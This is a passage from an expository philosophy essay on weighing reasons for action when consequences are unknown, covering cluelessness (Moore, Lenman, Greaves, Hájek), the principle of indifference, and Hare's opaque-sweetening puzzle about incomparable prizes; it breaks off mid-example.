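# Weighing reasons for action when some of the consequences are unidentified

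## Reasons, weights and unidentified consequences

In ethics and decision theory, a reason for action is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. People often decide what to do by comparing these reasons, which philosophers call weighing them. But nobody can identify more than a few of an act's consequences, and the unidentified ones may matter more. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that consequences affect what people ought to do, and it is hardest for those who think that only consequences do.

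Suppose a man is deciding whether to drive a friend to the station. Without the lift, she may well miss her train. This is an identified reason, meaning that he can state it, say which option it supports and give his evidence for it. His choice will also have consequences he knows far less about. His car will hold up some drivers and let others through, and the train she catches will determine which stranger she sits beside. Any of these differences could matter more, for good or ill, than whether she gets home on time. The remainder consists of all the consequences that he has not identified or cannot evaluate.

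There are three possible views of how the unidentified consequences should affect his decision. The first is that they cancel the identified reason, so he no longer has any reason to offer the lift. The second is that he still has a reason to drive her but cannot conclude that driving her is the better option. The third is that they only lower his confidence, so he should drive her but be less sure that this will turn out for the best. An argument against the first view is easily mistaken for an argument against the second.

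The British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) gave something close to the third answer. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, he observed that any act will probably, in time, help to bring about good or evil for many people, and so has a rightness or wrongness "of which we know nothing". He concluded that nobody is ever certain that an act is right. He still thought that people are more likely to do their duty if they reflect than if they act on a whim, and that they must be content with that.

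*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) defends a version of the second answer for impartial altruists, people who aim to do good and count everyone's welfare equally. A reply, *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* (2026), grants that unknown unknowns may overturn our conclusions but still recommends starting from the reasons for and against particular actions.

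### Pro tanto reasons and the balance of reasons

A pro tanto reason counts for or against an action to some degree, and other reasons can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the example of a joke that is funny but will embarrass someone. The humor is a reason to tell the joke, and the embarrassment is a reason not to. If the embarrassment outweighs the humor, the speaker ought to keep quiet. If neither reason outweighs the other, she may tell the joke, but it is not true that she ought to.

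The weight of a reason is how much it matters to the verdict about what to do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, Sarah has promised to visit her mother but would find it more restful to stay at home. If she is only a little tired, the promise has more weight. An outweighed reason remains a reason. Metz's *Reasons and Oughts* (2018) describes someone who is late for a meeting but has a stronger reason to stay and look after his mother. He should stay, but it still makes sense for him to regret missing the meeting.

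Ross's older term for much the same thing was "prima facie duty". An act has this character when it is of a kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. Ross apologised for the phrase because it suggests a type of duty, which it is not, and because "prima facie" (at first sight) suggests an appearance that may be illusory, whereas he meant an objective feature of the situation. The term also does not quite match the modern one. According to *What Are Prima Facie Duties?*, Ross lacked today's concept of a reason, although his views are best restated with it. He also held that the force of a promise, his favourite example, does not depend on the total good it produces, which raises an issue discussed later.

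The balance of reasons is what the reasons favour once the agent has weighed them all together. Two people can agree that the friend's train is a reason to drive her but disagree about whether the balance favours driving. So pointing to the train doesn't answer somebody who thinks the balance is unsettled. An answer has to include some claim about the unidentified consequences, even if only that the man may ignore them.

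### Two ways to defeat a reason

The epistemologist John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, first for reasons to believe things. In *Justification and Defeat*, a rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. For instance, an object looks red, but a reliable person who has examined it reports that it is white. An undercutting defeater removes the support for the conclusion without supporting the opposite. If red lamps are shining on the object, and such lamps can make things look red when they are not, its looking red is no longer a good reason to think it is red, though it may still be red.

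Reasons for action have counterparts to both. The embarrassment rebuts the case for telling the joke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the other kind a "disabler". If someone extracted a promise by coercion, for example, the coercion may stop the promise from being a reason at all. In Metz's example, you promised to return a friend's book, and the friend freely releases you. You then have no reason left to return it, and regret at keeping it would be out of place. In intermediate cases, a circumstance weakens a reason without removing it. For example, a person's need for help is perhaps a weaker reason to help when the trouble is their own fault.

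The remainder would rebut the reason for the lift only if it gave the man some ground for thinking that the unidentified consequences count against driving. It would undercut that reason only if it broke the link between the lift and the good of catching the train. A cancelled train would do that, but a stranger's delay at a junction would not, because the friend still gets home. Most of the remainder looks like the stranger's delay, so the answer that it cancels the reason outright is the least plausible of the three, at least for a case like this one.

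But undercutting can happen at another point. The man believes that driving her is better overall because driving her gets her to the train. Someone could accept that getting her to the train is a perfectly good reason to drive her but deny that it supports his belief, given how much that belief covers. The second answer is best understood this way.

An agent can't check a reason for every possible defeater, because the list may be endless. Metz discusses Garrett Cullity's proposal that an agent with no evidence to the contrary may assume that the defeaters which are normally absent are absent now. Pekka Väyrynen objects by imagining a nasty world where something usually does defeat a promise. People there could not assume that conditions were normal, yet a promise might still be a reason whenever nothing defeated it. Metz replies that expectations of normality would shift to suit that world.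 Either way, the assumption draws on knowledge of how things usually go. The man knows how things usually go with trains and with friends who want to catch them, but he has no track record to consult for the total effects of giving people lifts, so Cullity's assumption protects the reason better than it protects the verdict.

### Adding the weights

The simplest account of weighing is addition. Give each reason r a number w(r), positive if it counts for an action and negative if it counts against, and add the numbers up for each action a:

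W(a) = Σ w(r), summed over the reasons r that hold of a.

The balance of reasons then favours the action with the highest total. Nair's *"Adding Up" Reasons* gives the example of a cinema and a restaurant across a toll bridge. Neither is worth the toll alone, but the two together are. If the cinema and the restaurant each have a weight of 3 and the toll has a weight of −5, crossing for only one totals −2 and crossing for both totals +1.

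Expected value is an instance of the same scheme. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Each possible outcome serves as a reason, and its weight is its value times its probability. Suppose that catching the train is worth 10 and missing it 0, that the friend has a 0.9 chance of catching it with the lift and a 0.5 chance on foot, and that the drive costs the man 2 in lost time. Then

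W(lift) = 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and W(no lift) = 0.5 × 10 = 5.

Judged by the identified consequences alone, giving the lift is better than staying at home by 2. Let D be the value of all the unidentified consequences of giving the lift minus the value of those of staying at home. (Consequences that both options share cancel out.) Counting all the consequences, giving the lift is better by 2 + D, so the man's decision depends on what he can say about D.

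He might be entitled to treat D as equally likely to fall anywhere between −50 and +50. Its average is then zero, so the expected advantage of the lift is still 2. But the lift turns out better only if D is above −2, which has a 52 per cent chance. The lift therefore still has Ross's greater likelihood, but only barely. This is a numerical example of the third answer, that the verdict stands but confidence in it falls.

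Or his evidence might not support any one average for D. Perhaps all he can say is that the average lies between −50 and +50. The expected advantage of the lift then lies between −48 and +52, so he can't tell whether it is positive. The reason to drive her has the same weight as before, but whether he should drive her is unsettled. The two situations are easy to confuse because they involve the same pair of numbers, but he knows the odds of the outcomes only in the first. Much of the disagreement over particular cases is about which situation the agent is in. The case of malaria nets introduces three rival ways of weighing reasons when the evidence doesn't support a single average.

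The identified reason would be cancelled if the train were not running. The good of catching the train would disappear from both totals, and the lift would still have its cost of 2. D cannot cancel the reason in this way, however large it is.

All of this assumes that weights add, and sometimes they do not. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go for a run, yet together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. If each has a weight of −3, addition gives −6 when the correct total might be −2. Keeling proves in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that no weights work for some versions of the case. Suppose one ought to run when it is both hot and raining, or neither, and ought not to when it is only one of them. If each factor scores +1 when present and −1 when absent, with weights w₁ for heat and w₂ for rain, the weights must satisfy w₁ −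 w₂ < 0 for the hot, dry day and −w₁ + w₂ < 0 for the cool, rainy one. Adding these gives 0 < 0, which is impossible.

Defenders of addition answer that heat and rain matter only because they make running miserable, and that the misery is the basic reason. Basic reasons may still add, as long as they do not overlap. For example, the facts that a shot would cause pain and that it would cause severe pain describe one harm, which should be counted only once. Keeling thinks this answer deals with heat and rain but not with the whole difficulty. Some actions are right if at least one of two factors is present, and others only if both are. Keeling argues that an additive model that captures either pattern fails to capture the other.

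The calculation with D treated the remainder as a separate term. That is legitimate only if what the man has not identified does not change the weight of what he has identified. This seems a safe assumption in the station case, but it is less safe when an unidentified fact could change the value of the outcome he is aiming at.

### Four kinds of unidentified consequence

The remainder, which we have so far discussed as a whole, contains at least four kinds of thing, and there is no reason to expect one approach to suit them all.

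Sometimes there is no evidence that an act makes a consequence more or less likely. The man's car will delay a stranger, and the delay might spare the stranger an accident or cause one. He has no evidence that either is more likely if he drives than if he stays at home. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves calls such cases simple and argues, against James Lenman, that they are no real threat to decision-making.

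Other outcomes are hard to rank. Suppose that catching the train leads the friend to take a post abroad, and missing it leads her to stay and care for her father. One can describe both lives in detail and still find neither better, without thinking them exactly equal. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) called such things "imprecisely equally good" and noted that they may remain so even if one improves. Better forecasting does not help here, because we could predict both lives and still be unable to rank them.

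Other consequences have evidence on both sides. If the man gives lifts regularly, the friendship may deepen, but the friend may also put off learning to drive. He has some grounds for expecting each effect and no good way to weigh them against each other. He cannot treat the possibilities as symmetrical, as he can with the delayed stranger, because the grounds for each are quite different. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and regards it as the pressing problem.

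The last kind of consequence is one that the agent has never conceived of. In an example from Judith Thomson, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person comes home and flips a light switch. By a coincidence that nobody could have foreseen, this causes a flash of lightning in the neighbour's house and burns the neighbour badly. The person had never considered that outcome, so they had not assigned it even a low probability and could not include it in a calculation of expected value. DiGiovanni calls this condition "unawareness" and distinguishes it from ordinary uncertainty, which concerns futures that one can at least describe.

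The cases below take the four kinds in this order.

### What an agent ought to do, and on what basis

Given all the facts, Thomson's householder ought not to flip the switch, because flipping it will burn the neighbour. Given what the householder can know, flipping it is not wrong. *Not knowing everything that matters*, an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that Derek Parfit took these to be two senses of moral words such as "ought" and "wrong". An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true.

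Philosophers disagree about which sense matters when someone is deciding what to do. *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* (Kiesewetter 2011) begins with a doctor whose evidence shows that treatment A will cure a patient and treatment B will kill him, when in fact A will kill him and B will cure him. Objectivists such as G. E. Moore hold that the doctor ought to give B, while perspectivists hold that she ought to give A. Ross took the objectivist side in 1930, writing that if fuller knowledge showed another act to be his duty, that act had been right all along, though nobody should blame him for missing it. By the end of the decade he had adopted a perspectivist view.

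A case from Frank Jackson is a harder problem for objectivism. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint but not completely cure it. One of drugs B and C is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but she cannot tell which is which. If relief is worth 8, a cure 10 and death −1,000, then A has an expected value of about 8, while B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −495. She should plainly give A, even though it is the only drug she knows is not the best one given all the facts.

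Objectivists usually reply that Jill would be to blame for giving B or C, even though one of them is what she ought to give. Kiesewetter answers that this leaves her without guidance. She wants to know what to do, and a fact-relative "ought" can direct her only towards a drug that she would be reckless to choose. That seems right, at least for the "ought" that people use in deliberation.

It also explains why unidentified consequences are mainly a problem for the evidence-relative "ought". Relative to all the facts, the stranger's delay either did harm or did not, and it counts for whatever weight it has. But the man at the station does not have all the facts, so he has to decide on his evidence, which includes the fact that his list is incomplete.

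The phrase "given the evidence" raises a complication. According to the article in The Philosophers' Magazine, no limited set of facts can settle what anyone ought to do. Suppose a child is drowning in the pond in front of you. Whether you ought to jump in depends on further facts, such as whether two more children are drowning in the pond behind you. However many facts one adds, another relevant fact always remains. If this is right, an evidence-relative verdict can never rest on the identified reasons alone. It also needs some attitude to what the evidence leaves out, whether a probability, a default assumption like Cullity's, or a decision to set those things aside.

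Evidence also changes. An adviser who knows that C is the cure will tell Jill that she ought to give C, and Kiesewetter spends much of the paper reconciling such advice with the view that "ought" depends on the agent's perspective. So in most of the remaining cases, some information would settle the question if the agent could get it. The exception is outcomes that can't be ranked. If the post abroad and the years with her father are only imprecisely equal, someone who knew every fact about both lives still couldn't rank one above the other.

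## Helping someone across a road: effects with no evidence either way

The man who drives his friend to the station will delay a stranger, and he has no evidence about whether the delay will do good or harm. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that our ignorance of remote effects threatens every judgment about which act is best. He held that an act is a duty only if it would produce more good than any alternative. Nobody could show this, he wrote in chapter 5, without knowing the effects of every possible alternative "throughout an infinite future". He concluded that ethics cannot supply a list of duties. At most, he thought, we might work out which of the few alternatives people are likely to consider will probably have the best results.

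Even the conclusion that one act is probably better overall depends on what Moore called a "large postulate", that the act's later effects will not generally reverse the balance of good in the period we can foresee. When people compare two acts, they look ahead a few days, months or years, and no rational person relies on forecasts beyond a few centuries. Moore thought that nobody had proved the postulate. An act may change the universe permanently, and any permanent difference is relevant to the comparison. We also know far too little about causes to predict what the later differences will be.

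Moore did suggest a possible defence. As time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whichever act the agent chose, so the effects of the act may dwindle to "trifling modifications". J. J. C. Smart later compared them to the ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. But Moore said only that further investigation might establish this, and he accepted that without a proof we have no rational ground for calling any act even probably right. *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* then assumes the postulate, and Moore observed that all the usual arguments about conduct rely on this assumption.

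### How a short delay changes who is born

An example from Greaves shows why the comparison with ripples fails. Someone walking home stops to help an old lady across the road, which slightly changes when both of them reach each later point on their journeys. They hold up some people by a few seconds and let others past, and those people affect others in turn. Some of the people affected will conceive a child that day. If the timing of intercourse changes by even a few seconds, a different sperm will almost certainly fertilise the egg, and a different child will be born.

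Everything this child does, and everything the other child would have done, depends partly on the decision to stop. The lives of the child's descendants depend on it too, and the number of people whose existence depends on it grows with each generation. The difference between what one person does in a lifetime and what another would have done will usually matter more than one old lady's safe crossing. The unforeseeable effects are therefore much larger than the foreseen one.

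James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) uses this fact against consequentialism, the view that only consequences determine whether an act is right. A reader's letter in Reasonable Faith's *Consequentialism and the Problem of Evil* (2015) retells his best-known story. Around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit called Richard raids a village and kills everyone except a pregnant woman named Angie, whom he spares out of sudden pity. Angie is a distant ancestor of Hitler. Judged by its actual consequences, sparing her looks like a catastrophe, but we can't be sure, because it also changed who else was born over the next two thousand years and may have prevented the birth of somebody worse.

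MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out an argument against consequentialism. Many of the most important acts, and a great many trivial ones, affect who is born, so their foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of their actual consequences. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, it is almost impossible to tell whether any of these acts is right. The Holocaust also changed who was born, so it should be almost impossible to tell whether Hitler was wrong to start it. He plainly was wrong, so consequentialism is false.

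A consequentialist could object that such distant effects are not consequences of the original act. In ordinary speech, we often treat another person's free choice as breaking a causal chain, so we would call the Holocaust Hitler's doing and not Richard's. According to the MIT notes, this objection is probably not in the spirit of consequentialism. Our reasons to give to famine relief, for instance, do not seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused the famine.

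### Why the effects cancel only in expectation

Greaves explains why we cannot answer Lenman by saying that the good and bad effects will roughly cancel out. Suppose that helping the old lady makes 10,000 independent differences to the world, each as likely to be good as bad, and each worth 10, the same as her safe crossing. The typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of differences, so its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it may vary around its average, is √10,000 × 10 = 1,000. The chance that the differences cancel exactly is only about 0.8 per cent, and if they don't, their total, whether good or bad, is larger than the value of the crossing. Greaves concludes that Moore's postulate, as a claim about actual consequences, is true in only about half of cases.

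The cancelling argument that she defends is about expected value. Take one possible remote effect, the rise of a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, and let v be its value, a very large negative number. Let p be the probability that the dictator arises if the pedestrian helps but not if she walks on. Let q be the probability that he arises if she walks on but not if she helps. (If he arises either way, he makes no difference to the comparison.) The contribution of this possibility to the expected advantage of helping is

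p × v − q × v = (p − q) × v.

For every causal story in which helping someone across the road leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking on does. The pedestrian should therefore treat the dictator as equally likely either way, so this possibility doesn't change the expected advantage of helping, however bad the dictator would be. The same reasoning applies to possible benefits, such as the birth of a great scientist, and to every other effect that she has no more reason to expect from one act than from the other. The expected advantage of helping therefore depends only on the effects she can foresee.

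The probabilities p and q must be very nearly equal, though she does not need to know what p is. If v is −1,000,000 and p exceeds q by one in 100,000, the contribution is −10, enough to cancel the whole value of the crossing.

### How strong is the remaining reason?

Let the crossing again be worth 10, and let D, as in the station case, be the net value of the unidentified consequences, this time of helping rather than walking on. Suppose that D has a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000. Then

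expected advantage of helping = 10 + 0 = 10,

probability that helping turns out better = P(D > −10) ≈ 0.504.

The expected advantage measures the weight of the reason to help, because it determines how much the pedestrian should be willing to give up to do so. She should stop if that means giving up 3, but not if it means giving up 12. She should make the same choices if there were no remote effects. The probability measures how confident she can be that helping is the better act once all effects are counted. With no remote effects, this probability would be 1. If the standard deviation of D were 10,000, it would be about 0.5004, but the expected advantage would still be 10.

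Lenman objects that, for a consequentialist, the visible reason to save a life is extremely weak and can hardly guide anyone, because it is only "a drop in the ocean" compared with the invisible consequences. Richard Yetter Chappell replies, in a piece also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, that the strength of the reason depends on the size of the drop, not the size of the ocean. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes include a similar point, that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. This seems right, because if remote effects did weaken the reason, the old lady's safety would matter less the longer the human race was going to last.

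A reason can be strong even if acting on it has no chance of producing the best result. In Jackson's case of Jill and the three drugs, Jill has a very strong reason to prescribe drug A, although she knows it is not the best of the three. So a probability of only 0.504 that an act will produce the best result does not show that the reason for it is weak.

Lenman also calls it "a sophistry" to treat an expected value of zero that reflects total ignorance like one that reflects knowledge that nothing significant will follow. The two situations are certainly different, and Chappell agrees that ignorance should cause far more anguish and a strong wish for more information. In the example, a perfect forecast of D would improve the pedestrian's expected result by about 394, nearly forty times the value of the crossing, but it would add nothing if she already knew that D was zero. She has no forecast,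 however, and the difference between the two situations gives her no reason to walk on.

A deeper question is why the pedestrian should rely on expected value at all. According to the MIT notes, Lenman argues that a consequentialist could justify this decision procedure only by showing that it actually produces the best results, which nobody can know. Chappell answers that no other procedure an agent could identify would be expected to do better over many similar decisions. But the pedestrian is making only one decision, and she may wonder why she should care about the average over many.

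Stochastic dominance, which *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) develops into a general decision theory, provides an answer that does not depend on repetition. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. Suppose the total value of the remote effects has the same probability distribution whether the pedestrian helps or walks on. Helping then shifts the whole distribution of results up by 10, which makes her at least slightly more likely to reach any given level of value.

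This holds even for distributions that have no average. *Exceeding Expectations* describes an agent, Alice, whose beliefs about the rest of the universe's welfare follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so thick that its mean is undefined. The expected value of her total result is therefore undefined too, but an extra 10 still shifts the curve towards higher values. The paper also argues that great background uncertainty can make some otherwise optional choices rationally required, which would mean that it can sometimes strengthen the case for acting on a small known benefit. This reasoning requires more symmetry than the cancelling argument did, because the two acts must have the same distribution of remote results, not just the same average.

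### Does "no evidence" mean "equally likely"?

Lenman mainly objects to the claim that p equals q. That claim relies on the principle of indifference, which says we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Greaves gives the example of a book that somebody is about to take from a shelf, when all we know is that each cover has a single colour. Red gets a probability of one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a much lower one if they are red, blue, green and so on.

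Quantities that vary continuously raise the same difficulty, which philosophers call Bertrand's paradox. *Against Self-Location* (2024) discusses a needle whose position we can describe by either its angle from the vertical or the vertical distance between its ends. If every angle from 0 to 90 degrees is equally likely, the probability that the needle lies within 60 degrees of the vertical is two thirds. If every vertical distance from zero to the needle's full length is equally likely, the probability is one half, because a needle at 60 degrees rises to half its length. Many philosophers have concluded that we should abandon the principle of indifference.

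Greaves replies that these puzzles refute only an unrestricted version of the principle of indifference. Someone who knows nothing about a coin except that it is about to be tossed should surely give heads a probability of one half. Medical research relies on similar reasoning, because interpreting a trial's results requires an assumption about how probable each hypothesis was beforehand, and researchers usually choose a "flat" one that favours none. A person who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for believing their doctor. Greaves admits that nobody yet knows how to state the correct restricted principle, but she thinks it clearly covers stories about the remote effects of helping an old lady.

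We have good reason to agree with her about these stories, because however finely we divide the ways helping could lead to a dictator, we can divide the ways walking on could lead to one just as finely. With the books, by contrast, the trouble arises because we can divide "not red" into many colours while leaving "red" whole.

The match requires an assumption as well as ignorance, though. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) examines a single trial that must end in success or failure. The principle of indifference initially gives each outcome a probability of one half. If we add that success is good, the principle no longer applies, because something now distinguishes the outcomes. To use it again, we have to assume explicitly that whether the trial succeeds is independent of whether success is good.

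The pedestrian has to make a similar assumption. Helping is kinder than walking on and takes longer, so the two acts are not interchangeable, and she must assume that these differences do not make a future dictator more or less likely. She has good grounds for this, since tiny accidents of timing determine which sperm fertilises an egg, and nothing we know connects kindness at a roadside with the character of a child born a century later. But these grounds come from knowledge of how the world works, and a lack of evidence would not by itself justify setting p equal to q.

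In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) doubts that Greaves can appeal to indifference even in simple cases. He prefers to rely on objective chances, which are often much more stable than outcomes. Whether a coin lands heads depends on exactly how someone tosses it, but the chance of heads is one half whoever tosses it. Similarly, he argues, arriving at a pub slightly earlier or later makes no difference, or almost none, to the chance that a future Hitler is conceived.

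Hájek compares acts to dropping balls through the rows of pegs on a Galton board. Nobody can predict the path of a single ball, but the balls collect at the bottom in a bell shape, and moving the release point to the left moves the whole bell to the left. In the same way, we can know that one act has better prospects than another. His main example compares donating to Oxfam with serial killing, where the gap is enormous. In the road case, "almost none" may not be good enough, because a difference of one in 100,000 could outweigh the benefit of the crossing. The pedestrian would still need some indifference reasoning to treat any such difference as equally likely to favour either act.

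Chappell thinks the consequentialist does not need the principle. The possibility that a child you save might be an ancestor of a future Hitler is no reason against saving the child unless saving the child makes a future Hitler more likely. This puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, but it does not avoid the issue. Saying that the total expected advantage is still 10 already treats the average of D as zero, and a critic can ask what justifies that. Elinor Mason's *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) argues more modestly that practical rationality as a whole depends on the principle, even though we cannot defend it independently. If so, Lenman's objection applies to everyone who plans ahead and gives no special reason to reject consequentialism, but the principle could still be false.

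The cancelling argument therefore works well for effects that depend only on accidents of timing, but it is disputed how much of the remainder is like that. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. Even helping an old lady might have systematic tendencies, for example if people who see it become more considerate or drivers who have to wait become more reckless. That would make the case complex, like that of the malaria nets. DiGiovanni argues that the symmetry also fails for consequences nobody has conceived of, an argument that belongs with the case of advocacy for digital minds.

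### Accepting that we rarely know what is right

Even if the cancelling argument succeeds, the pedestrian has only a 0.504 chance of having chosen the act with the better consequences, so she has almost no idea whether she did her duty as Moore defines it. Joe Slater (*The Journal of Ethics*, 2026) suggests that consequentialists can accept this, because widespread ignorance of which acts are right does not show that their theory of rightness is false. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, makes a similar argument by comparison with scepticism about the external world. The possibility that we know little about the world does not refute the realist view that it exists independently of our minds.

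Chappell adds that what matters and whether we can find out how to promote it are separate questions. If opening a magic box would either cause or prevent a future holocaust, and you had no idea which, you would have no way of choosing well. It would still be absurd to conclude that the holocaust does not matter.

This reply addresses the last step of Lenman's argument, where he insists that we can tell that the Holocaust was wrong. A consequentialist who accepts ignorance has to say that we can't be sure it was wrong relative to all the facts. That is hard to believe, but it is easier to accept alongside the evidence-relative "ought". The foreseeable result of Hitler's decision was the murder of millions of people, and the cancelling argument does not weaken that reason against it. Slater does not expect accepting ignorance to satisfy many people, and suggests that their dissatisfaction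 may reveal something about what we demand from a moral theory. One plausible demand is that it should guide us, and expected value can do that even when we don't know which act is objectively right.

Slater also points to "closed scenarios", whose descriptions rule out massive remote effects. Suppose the pedestrian and the old lady are the last two people alive and have only an hour to live. D is then close to zero, and a consequentialist can be confident that helping is right. Lenman had suggested that acts without large remote effects might give consequentialists absurdly strong reasons, because nothing would dilute them. But if remote effects do not dilute reasons, helping her cross is worth 10 both here and on a busy street.

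Hájek questions whether the problem is ignorance at all. When Greaves says that there is a fact about which future each act would produce, she assumes determinism, the view that the state of the world and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. Hájek argues that determinism does not guarantee such a fact. Suppose that you help the old lady when you could have gone to the pub. There is no fact about whether you would have entered the pub 17 or 18 milliseconds after a given second, yet the difference might determine who was born for the rest of history. Even if God told you which arrival time was best, you could not control your movements precisely enough to choose it.

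If Hájek is right, there may be no single history that would have followed if the pedestrian had walked on. It is then unclear what the 0.504 is a probability of, because the figure depends on comparing the history that follows from helping with one that may not exist. The expected advantage of 10 avoids this problem, since calculating it requires only the probabilities of different outcomes given each act.

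## Two boxes and a dollar: prizes that cannot be ranked

The cancelling argument relied on giving each remote effect a value and comparing its probability under the two acts. But some outcomes, such as the two lives open to the man's friend (abroad, or at home with her father), have no single value. Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) presents a puzzle about whether a small, certain benefit should settle a choice when such outcomes are also at stake.

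Suppose the prizes are vouchers for a walking holiday and a course of piano lessons, and the chooser has no preference between them. Somebody tosses a fair coin to decide which voucher goes into which of two opaque boxes, then puts a dollar in the right-hand box. The chooser sees the dollar go in but does not know how the coin landed. She may take one box.

| | The holiday is on the right | The lessons are on the right |
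|---|---|---|
| Take the right-hand box | holiday + $1 | lessons + $1 |
| Take the left-hand box | lessons | holiday |

She may certainly take the right-hand box, but the puzzle is whether she must. The dollar is an identified reason for taking it, and she can't name any reason for taking the other. Yet whichever way the coin fell, the dollar would not make her prefer the right-hand box if she could see inside both.

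### Why the prizes are not equal in value

If the prizes were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it better than the other. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, gives the example of a dollar bill and four quarters, where adding a penny to either makes it worth more than the other. In our case, the chooser prefers the holiday with a dollar to the holiday alone, but still has no preference between the holiday with a dollar and the lessons. Hare calls this attitude insensitive to mild sweetening. It is characteristic of indeterminate comparisons, in which neither option is better and the two are not equally good.

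*Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2014) gives a much graver example. Your mother is in the path of a flood, your father is in the path of an avalanche, and you can save only one of them. You then remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not of avalanche victims. If your mother died, you would rather have the counselling than not, but this doesn't help you decide whom to save.

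Ryan Doody (2019), in *Parity, prospects, and predominance*, explains why a single number cannot represent the value of such a prize. Suppose the holiday's value is r. Since the chooser prefers neither prize, the value of the lessons must also be r. Adding a dollar to the holiday raises its value above r, so she ought to prefer it to the lessons, but she doesn't.

Many theorists therefore represent values with a set of functions, each assigning a number to every outcome. One outcome is better than another only if every function ranks it higher. Suppose one function gives the holiday 10 and the lessons 6, another gives the holiday 6 and the lessons 10, and both add 0.1 for the dollar. Both rank the holiday with the dollar above the holiday alone. But the first ranks the holiday with the dollar above the lessons, by 10.1 to 6, and the second ranks it below them, by 6.1 to 10.

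Philosophers disagree about what explains this pattern. Ruth Chang holds that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others think it is vague which of the two is better. Schoenfield doubts that appealing to vagueness would solve the puzzle.

### The case for taking the dollar

Hare's simplest argument is that the chooser has a reason to take the right-hand box and knows of no reason to take the left-hand one. It is irrational to do something you have no reason to do when you have a reason to do something else.

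Hare also compares the boxes' prospects, meaning the possible outcomes of taking each box and their probabilities. In a simpler game, a single box contains either the holiday or the lessons, depending on a coin toss, and the chooser can take it with or without a dollar. She plainly ought to take the dollar. Her prospects are the same in the original game, which gives her an even chance of each prize, with or without a dollar. If prospects alone determine what it is rational to choose, she ought to take the dollar there too.

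Hare develops this idea into a theory called prospectism, which permits an option only if it has the highest expected value on at least one acceptable value function. On the function that gives the holiday 10 and the lessons 6,

right-hand box = 0.5 × 10.1 + 0.5 × 6.1 = 8.1,

left-hand box = 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.

The other function gives the same totals. Any function that assigns the dollar a positive value gives the right-hand box the higher total, because the half chances of the two prizes add the same amount to both totals.

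Ralf Bader reaches the same verdict in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), using the principle that, without appeal to long-run averages, gave the pedestrian a reason to help. For any given prize, the right-hand box is at least as likely as the left to yield something as good, and it is more likely to yield something as good as the holiday with a dollar.

### The case for leaving it

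Suppose she opens the boxes. If the holiday is on the right, she must choose between the holiday with a dollar and the lessons, and she has no preference. If the lessons are on the right, she has no preference either. So she knows before looking that full information would leave her free to take either box. According to the view Hare calls "deferentialism", she may adopt now the attitude she would have then. He finds this view attractive, though he leans towards prospectism.

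Bales and colleagues defend the freedom to take either box with a principle they call Competitiveness, which says that an option is permissible if its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative, whatever the state of the world. They think this also explains why the game with one box is different. With one box, the chooser prefers the result of taking the dollar whichever prize is in the box. With two boxes, taking the dollar also changes which prize she gets, and she doesn't prefer the result in either case.

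Schoenfield starts from the idea that people who care about results calculate expected values because they don't know what the results will be. She therefore proposes a principle called LINK, part of which is that an agent who is certain that neither of two options will bring about more value than the other is not required to choose either one over the other. If everyone knows that neither kale nor spinach is healthier than the other, a doctor who insists on spinach is no longer giving advice about health. Schoenfield thinks a theory that requires the agent to choose the right-hand box makes the same mistake, and she accuses it of an "expected-value fetish".

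Schoenfield's own version of the puzzle is moral. You have to deliver a cash donation either to a meals program for homeless people or to an arts program in a poor school, and the two are on a par. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but you can't remember which is which. A man with a heavy suitcase is walking east on a hot day, and if you drive east you can give him a lift. LINK implies that you may drive west. Many readers will find this harder to accept than leaving a dollar in a box. She suggests that driving west might show bad character even though it is permissible.

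### Breaking the prizes into parts

Bales and colleagues object to Hare's argument about reasons with a story about a man whose house has burnt down. A charity has two vouchers for him, one for a suit shop and one for a casual clothes shop. It puts each voucher in a separate box, tossing a coin to decide which goes where, and adds a dollar to the right-hand box. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left-hand box and the charity also adds a suit to each box.

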